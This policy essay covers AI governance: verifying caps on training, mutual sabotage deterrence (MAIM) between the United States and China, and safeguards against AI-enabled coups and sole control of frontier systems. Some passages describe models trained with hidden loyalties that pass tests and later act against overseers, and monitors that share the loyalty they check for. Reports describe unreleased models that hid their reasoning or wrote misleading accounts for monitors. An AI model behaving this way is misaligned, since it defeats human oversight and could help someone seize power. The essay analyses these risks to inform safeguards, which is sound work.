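Inspectors could already check compliance with limits on things they can count, such as the number of chips in declared data centres, if the host let them in. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public. A developer's promises about its internal work can also be checked if the developer cooperates. For example, an embedded evaluator with enough access could probably tell whether Anthropic was keeping its 14-day wait before using a new model for research.

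A cap on training between the United States and China would need a register of existing chips, computers that both trusted, and inspectors with regular access to data centres in both countries. The inspectors could adapt the managed access used in chemical inspections to protect trade secrets. If the cap were as high as 10^26 FLOP, inspections and whistleblowers might give reasonable assurance before all the new verification devices were ready. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would depend much more on unfinished technology. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. If training kept becoming six times more efficient each year, a system designed to detect groups of 1,000 chips would need to detect groups of 28 after two years.

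It may never be possible to check small experiments without surveillance that most democracies would reject, and a small secret data centre full of AI researchers could be almost as hard to find. Baker and colleagues would use inspections to monitor the newest capabilities, so that governments had time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They do not expect inspections to hold back any particular capability for ever. This approach would suit a temporary slowdown better than a halt lasting decades.

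## Deterrence by sabotage as a substitute for agreement

A negotiated limit on training needs inspectors, trusted equipment and two willing governments. Some strategists think rival states could restrain each other without any of these, because each would sabotage the other's most dangerous AI project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this idea and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

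### How the standoff would work

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence and China is not. China cannot be sure that the United States would use it peacefully, or even keep control of it. Either failure could bring down the Chinese government, so China would disable the project while it still could. American officials foresee this and hold back. The same reasoning applies if China is ahead.

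Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The first country to reach this point might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

Sabotage would start small. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* summarises the steps, a state would begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally hostilities against things unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down. The proposal also includes measures to keep the standoff stable:

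- Governments discuss which projects they would consider threatening and how they would respond.
- They build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival loses hope of stopping them.
- They learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections.

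For the threat of sabotage to replace a signed agreement, five things have to be true:

1. A state can see that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence.
2. It would respond with sabotage.
3. The sabotage would work.
4. The rival believes the threat beforehand.
5. Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.

### Seeing the bid and deciding to act

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence by sabotage to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips and data centres are fairly easy to track but better algorithms are not. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them. A false alarm could also provoke an attack, for example if China bought huge numbers of chips for a national cloud service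 and American officials mistook this for a race to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is true, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a strategy that relies on spotting the right moment to attack than for most other strategies. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that security at most AI developers is lax enough for a capable state to find out what they are doing, and that a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. Arnold is less sure that there would be time to react.

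Even a government that saw the danger might do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the world treats training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also expect to catch up, or to steal the American model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, as they did with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply makes it believable that a government would order minor sabotage, such as a hack that delays a developer by two weeks, but the developer could easily tolerate such a short delay.

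### Whether sabotage would work

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but continued. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

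Defenders of MAIM emphasise how exposed the largest data centres are. They cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report which found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American sites for months. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that, during war in the Gulf, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages.

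Destroying a few buildings would still fall well short of stopping a national programme. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. About 2 per cent of them could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Since some frontier systems can now be built with well under 10^26 FLOP, a developer that lost its biggest site might be able to continue at a much smaller one.

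Sabotage that often fails may not deter anyone, because the prize is so large. Suppose a government values success at 100, a ruined attempt at −10 and not trying at 0. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, an attempt is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. Sabotage would have to work more than about 91 per cent of the time before giving up became the better choice. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) similarly argue that a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as one whose rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

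An attacker could threaten greater harm by including targets outside AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden project likely to fail. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need punishment to deter rivals strongly enough, and that using punishment would make MAIM much more likely to end in war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because sabotage would slow the rival down, make it spend money on defences and expose its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a policy, but it gives up much of the original claim, which was that MAIM would produce mutual restraint and not just a slower race.

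### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A rival can threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. American officials know that China would have to weigh this risk before attacking an American data centre. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

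If a state escalates gradually to show it is serious, as is usually suggested, its threat of sabotage becomes believable only after the first attacks, by which time deterrence has partly failed.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
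- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months.
- If both hold, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the overall probability falls when several fairly likely steps must all happen. They don't cover how long the standoff would last, which Delaney treats as a separate question that depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

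### Where the line lies

Recursion is hard to use as a clear limit because developers can approach it in small steps. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct the work. If they direct a little less of it each month, a Chinese analyst would struggle to say when the research became fully autonomous. Abecassis adds that this limit comes very late, when a rival may have little time left to respond.

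Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test them. Governments could clarify what they mean through regular talks and, if talks failed, use minor sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

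A rival can easily respect a vague warning against cyberattacks, because nobody shuts down another country's power grid in the course of ordinary business. But AI developers try to automate more of their research every day, and they can't tell from a vague warning how much is too much. Abecassis would prefer earlier and more visible limits, either on making advanced chips or on gathering many of them in one place. These would be easier to monitor but would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

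### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and his co-authors named mutual assured AI malfunction after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation, but the two kinds of deterrence work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI |
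| What has to survive for it to work | Enough weapons to strike back | The ability to sabotage the rival's project |
| How likely the response is to succeed | Very likely | Uncertain |
| What a state does while deterrence holds | Keeps its weapons but does not use them | Refrains from building the system |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the standard response. He and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side knows that the other might strike on a false alarm and is tempted to strike first. A state might also hurry to finish its superintelligence, hoping to use it to block the attack.

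Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue, for example, that a state need not know who sabotaged its AI project to be discouraged from trying again. But unlike Iran, China and the United States could respond to sabotage with nuclear weapons.

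Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires governments to leave their AI projects open to attack, much as the ABM Treaty left each superpower open to the other's missiles. The superpowers had a written treaty, satellites to check compliance and a commission to settle doubts, while two governments relying on MAIM might have only spies to find out what the other is doing.

### Private data centres as targets

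In the United States, most of the targets would belong to companies, which have no say in the threats that governments exchange. Help Net Security reports that about a month after the attacks on Amazon's sites, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf. Iran then threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, part of the Stargate project, but did not strike it. Iran does not seem to have been trying to stop a superintelligence, but the episode shows how easily a company's buildings can become part of a conflict between states.

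If China warned Washington that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, Alder's developer might never hear about the warning, and no American law would require it to comply. If the developer went ahead, China might attack a data centre that was also serving Alder to hospitals. For deterrence to work, the US government would have to control what its developers did in training, which it has so far left to them. Abecassis suggests that the government might instead let companies race ahead for fear of losing.

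Developers also have good reasons to strengthen their security. Anthropic postponed its next large training run partly to protect its weights better, and the EU's AI Act requires strong cybersecurity for the most capable models. Yet Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of security among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Few companies or regulators are likely to accept such a policy, because thieves, terrorists and hostile states could exploit the weaknesses it left.

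### Signs that governments have adopted the idea

Mazarr found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think in terms of deterrence by sabotage. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. President Trump's refusal to slow down also suggests that he does not expect China to sabotage the country that is winning.

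In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, recommended in *Superpowers and AGI* that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report as saying that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and as calling missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The report recommended diplomatic channels to China as well as the exercise, but not the air strikes that TechRadar's headline suggests.

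The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The article pointed to the institute's links with former officials and expressed fear that the idea could become policy.

Some researchers at RAND recommend almost the reverse of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that it can keep advancing and a rival has less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. These strategies would make a war over AI less likely but would not limit what either country builds.

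### Fear, recognition and the path to a treaty

A state that stopped short of superintelligence only because it feared sabotage would not have accepted any limit. It would be obliged to stop in the way that the victim of H. L. A. Hart's gunman is obliged to hand over his money, and its restraint would last until it could hide or defend its project.

A state may accept a rule out of self-interest, so recognition can rest on fear. Washington and Beijing could each declare that nobody should fully automate AI research, and admit that the rule applied to them. MAIM would be harder to accept, because each government would have to concede that a rival's sabotage of its own project could be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja describe such sabotage as self-defence and think governments will come to agree. The Global Times editorial suggests that China does not yet agree, and American officials would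 be no more willing to accept a Chinese attack on Texas.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a step towards a treaty. Governments have little reason to admit inspectors today, but they might do so to show that a project is harmless and so avoid an attack. The ability to sabotage a rival would also help enforce an agreement. They acknowledge that only minimal forms of MAIM can work without new treaties and that the more stable forms include verification. Those more stable forms are therefore close to being agreements themselves.

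Abecassis argues that this plan is circular. A state would demand inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it might not know which projects were dangerous. It could threaten something else, but he calls that blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

Fear of sabotage could also make inspections less welcome. A government that expects an attack would see a list of the chip facilities declared under MIRI's draft treaty as a list of targets, and would be safer scattering its chips and keeping their locations secret. Before declaring any facilities, it would probably want a promise that nobody would attack those that kept to the rules. This promise would be narrower than the one Mazarr proposes, and each government would have to trust it enough to give up secrecy and dispersal, its best protection.

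## Proposals to keep any one company or government from sole control

A treaty or the threat of sabotage might restrain a rival country's AI project, but neither would do much to stop a president, general or chief executive from using a frontier system to seize power at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

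Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the government running, and either group could refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

### Three ways to do without supporters

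Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors, one of which is AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that put his orders above the law, perhaps arguing that a rival army was automating faster.

A developer's chief executive, or a few engineers, could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve them secretly. The model would pass the army's tests, then act against the government after the army had put it in charge of weapons. If the developer also used the model to build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them.

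The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Suppose a few people, working for a company, a government or both, control the only model that is better than any human expert at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. They could gain power gradually, and by the time they did anything plainly illegal, it might be too late to stop them.

The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* fall partly to developers and partly to governments.

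| Safeguard | Who has to act | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with a coup, and write the same rule into government contracts | Developers | Heads of state, officials and the developer's own executives |
| Let outsiders examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | Developers | Executives and engineers |
| Protect the weights and the training process | Developers | Insiders who want an unrestricted copy |
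| Disclose what models can do and how the company uses its compute; share the strongest models with several independent bodies | Developers | Executives, and any agency that wants sole access |
| Require all this by law, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive | Governments | Developers |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers, and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup | Governments | Suppliers, generals and heads of state |
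| Avoid a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary | Governments | The government itself |

Several of these proposals work only if the state and the developer each accept limits set by the other. If a president told Alder to plan the arrest of the supreme court, the developer's training should make Alder refuse. Government auditors would check that Alder also refused such an order from the developer's chief executive.

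A general may not be able to tell a safeguard from a hidden loyalty, because in both cases the developer has trained the model to disobey some orders. In September the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as a reason to exclude the company from defence work. A published list of refusals, which the army could test for itself, would help distinguish safeguards from hidden loyalties.

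The list would also be hard to write, because a careful plotter would split a coup into separate requests that might each have an innocent purpose. He would ask Alder for the positions of army units near the capital, then a draft emergency decree, then journalists' addresses. Someone outside his circle would have to see the requests together to recognise the plot, so refusals need to come with records that he cannot hide.

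### Who should own the leading project?

The last safeguard in the table concerns ownership, on which there are three main proposals.

| | Government project | Open Global Investment | Several developers under law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state, or a joint venture it controls | Shareholders around the world | Each company's investors |
| Who could misuse the leading system | The head of state or the project's leaders | Founders with extra votes, or a government that seizes the company | Whichever company pulls far ahead |
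| What should stop them | The constitution, Congress and the courts | Regulation of the company; shareholders and treaties that deter seizure | Regulators and rival companies |

The second and third can overlap, because several companies could each have shareholders around the world.

### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will be running the effort to build superintelligence by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expects developers and cloud providers to join, more or less voluntarily, a venture that works for the government much as Lockheed Martin does, and he does not expect the government to nationalise the companies outright.

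*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the US president control who receives scarce computing power and make companies accept defence contracts. Nobody outside the centralized project could then train a frontier system, even though the companies would still be privately owned.

Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for such a project:

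- **Command.** Superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies do not let chief executives command weapons like that. A company's head might even use it to overthrow the government.
- **Security.** A private company probably cannot protect its weights from Chinese intelligence without the state's help.
- **Safety.** A single project could spend part of its lead on making its systems safe, while competing companies would be afraid to slow down.

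The argument about command is strong against private control, but it gives too little weight to what makes governments safe to trust with weapons. One check Aschenbrenner relies on is that generals refuse illegal orders. Nuclear weapons leave that check in place, because a president with thousands of warheads still needs people to police the streets, but AI systems loyal to the president could remove that check.

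Secrecy would make this worse. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He wants the Senate to confirm the senior officials of a government AI project. Confirmation would help at the start, but senators could not supervise work they were not allowed to see. He also admits that he isn't confident the project would be competent.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating superintelligence as a national security contest is dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner never properly considers a pause. A government that took over the leading developers in order to beat China would find it awkward to stop. More generally, Adam Thierer points out in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings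 calls for central control. That pattern is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it does not show that AI is like the earlier technologies.

### Nationalisation and government stakes in 2026

Public ownership has very different supporters. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, an argument close to Aschenbrenner's about command. Italy's Five Star Movement wants "state-run artificial intelligence", according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). The same article quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who suspects that developers invite the government in to escape legal liabilities.

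The Trump administration is divided over a milder step, buying shares. In September, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Department of War's case against Anthropic, opposed both nationalisation and partial stakes, BOL News reported in *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent, while Anthropic had held no such talks.

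The US government could buy shares in AI developers, as it did in Intel, where it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no seat on the board. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends". But a stake like the one in Intel would give taxpayers a share of the profits and hardly any say over what a developer trained or who used it. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the developer less strictly. A "golden share", like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel, would be a better check because it carries a veto over particular decisions.

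### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving the leading project in private hands but opening its ownership to investors worldwide. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, probably the United States. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that countries with a share in the project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

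Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project shared equally among all Americans would score about 0.96 worldwide. Share ownership today scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still very unequal.

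Those figures are a better measure of money than of control. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share could have 1,000. If a company had a million ordinary shares and 1,001 founders' shares, the founders would own about 0.1 per cent of the company and outvote everybody else. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. Otherwise, a few people would still make the decisions even though the profits were shared.

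Under the plan, the host government would keep wide powers, including the power to block a product or to halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. This is close in form to mutual recognition, because the company accepts regulation and the government agrees not to seize the company. Bostrom describes the result as "a kind of dual veto".

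He recognises that a government would be strongly tempted to break its promise once the company became immensely valuable, so he suggests several ways to make expropriation harder:

1. Officials publicly pledge to respect the shareholders' rights.
2. Laws, treaties and overseas holding companies protect the investment.
3. The company keeps some data centres, and perhaps copies of the weights, in other countries.
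4. Foreign governments hold electronic keys that can together shut down the American data centres.
5. Influential people at home and abroad own shares, so they have a reason to oppose a seizure.

A pledge may lapse when the president who made it leaves office. Treaties might win foreign shareholders some compensation, like the crude oil that Texaco got from Libya, but compensation would be a poor substitute for a say over the most powerful technology in the world. Overseas data centres would give shareholders assets that the United States could not easily seize, but would also give thieves and foreign governments more places to take the model weights from.

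The keys are the most original idea. Each of M countries regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres run only while at least N messages arrive. It takes M − N + 1 countries to stop them by withholding their messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six. But the US government would have to let foreigners install an off switch in its most important computers. It would also physically control the buildings, so the keys would deter a seizure only if American engineers could not remove the mechanism or move the weights to other chips.

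Another weakness of Bostrom's plan is that a government can get much of what it wants without seizing anything. If it can halt a company's work until it is satisfied, it can demand a good deal from the company. Bostrom accepts that investors may fear this kind of "de facto expropriation". He also thinks ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI and that officials might have to work inside the company. That would bring the government and the company closer together, though the plan relies on each to check the other.

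Wide ownership can also work against safety. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, which moved the industry slightly closer to Bostrom's model. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, written before the sale, reported that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel. Shareholders who have to cover those bills may resist a pause as firmly as they would resist nationalisation. In a preamble to a later version of his proposal, Bostrom says he is not highly confident in the model and wants people to compare it with other models.

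### Several developers under law

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared having a single project with having several. They found it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively guessed that centralising would be worse because it would concentrate power. Both also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two reports are not independent support for that view.

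Having several developers is attractive because a plotter at one would face others with systems about as good as his own. Those systems could help detect his hacking or expose a hidden loyalty in his model, and the army could switch to another supplier. Companies also have a commercial reason to look for faults in one another's products.

Having several developers creates pressure to race. Bostrom notes that when one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it instead. Hadshar and Davidson reply in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that regulation can temper a race between companies, and that teams within a single project may race too. The United States mostly lacks such regulation. According to the Common Dreams article, no American authority can license or halt frontier AI. Export law, which the Commerce Department used in June, would be a strange way to stop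 American employees from using a model inside an American company.

Rivals also restrain one another only while they stay fairly close in capability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate the economy, raise an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would give back some of that power only if it chose to. The scenario is speculative, and the article presents it as such. Still, a regulator who relied on competition would need to know how far ahead the leader was, which might not be clear from the models on sale.

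### Models kept inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that these models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

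The sources are anonymous and some want training to stop, so they may have picked the most alarming cases. But other evidence supports the claim that the strongest models are not public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic's risk report had disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

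Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would help keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also create the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. When a developer releases Alder, thousands of outsiders learn what it can do, and a bank can use it to repair its own systems. If the developer keeps the next version for itself, its executives have an ability that nobody else can match or study. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

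Some outsiders do know about these models:

| Who | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff, whose reports the company can partly redact | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| The US executive | Promised early access to some models before a broad release | Told of a new model's capabilities before its release in June |
| The public | Risk reports, such as the one that disclosed Model 2 | Incident reports and the results the company chooses to publish |

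The entry on OpenAI and the executive comes from Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic's promise to give the government early access has an obvious gap, because access may never come due for a model the company doesn't intend to release. Sharing information only with the executive would also offer little protection against a president who wanted the model for himself.

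Congress appears to know much less. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that, after the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. State legislatures could require outside audits, but the New York legislator Alex Bores says that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat such proposals in Massachusetts and elsewhere. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

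A law could close part of the gap without forcing anyone to release a dangerous model. It might require developers to tell a congressional committee, within days of finishing a model, what it can do, who may use it without the usual safeguards, and how much compute each internal project receives. The compute figures matter because carrying out a secret plan would require chips. If a tenth of a company's chips were assigned to a project that only the chief executive could explain, the committee would know to ask about it.

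### Who can remove the check?

Most of these safeguards work only while the party holding the system cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI give their evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it. An engineer with access to the weights can run a copy of Alder without its filters, and a president can dismiss an inspector.

A check on a developer or government is harder to remove when someone else controls something they need. If the law required Alder's developer to stop using its strongest model whenever an evaluator lost access, and required the cloud provider to enforce this, the developer could not shut out the evaluator and keep using the model. The arrangement would be weaker for a developer that owned its data centres. It would fail if the government and the developer acted together, unless a court or legislature could find out and still had people willing to carry out its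 orders.

More capable AI systems make sole control more dangerous because whoever controls them needs less help from other people. Engineers can refuse to build a secret loyalty into a model, but a company loses that check when AI does the engineering. If the few people who train the model also train the AI that monitors it for secret loyalties, the monitor may share the loyalty it is meant to find. Outside auditors would need their own tools, preferably built on another developer's model, and the company would have to keep enough people on its training teams to make a secret hard to keep.

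Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want the safeguards in place before AI systems can give serious help with a coup. A president who already commanded an army of loyal drones would have no reason to sign a law against having one. Today neither the president nor any chief executive can be sure of ending up with the strongest system, so each has some reason to support rules that would bind whoever does.
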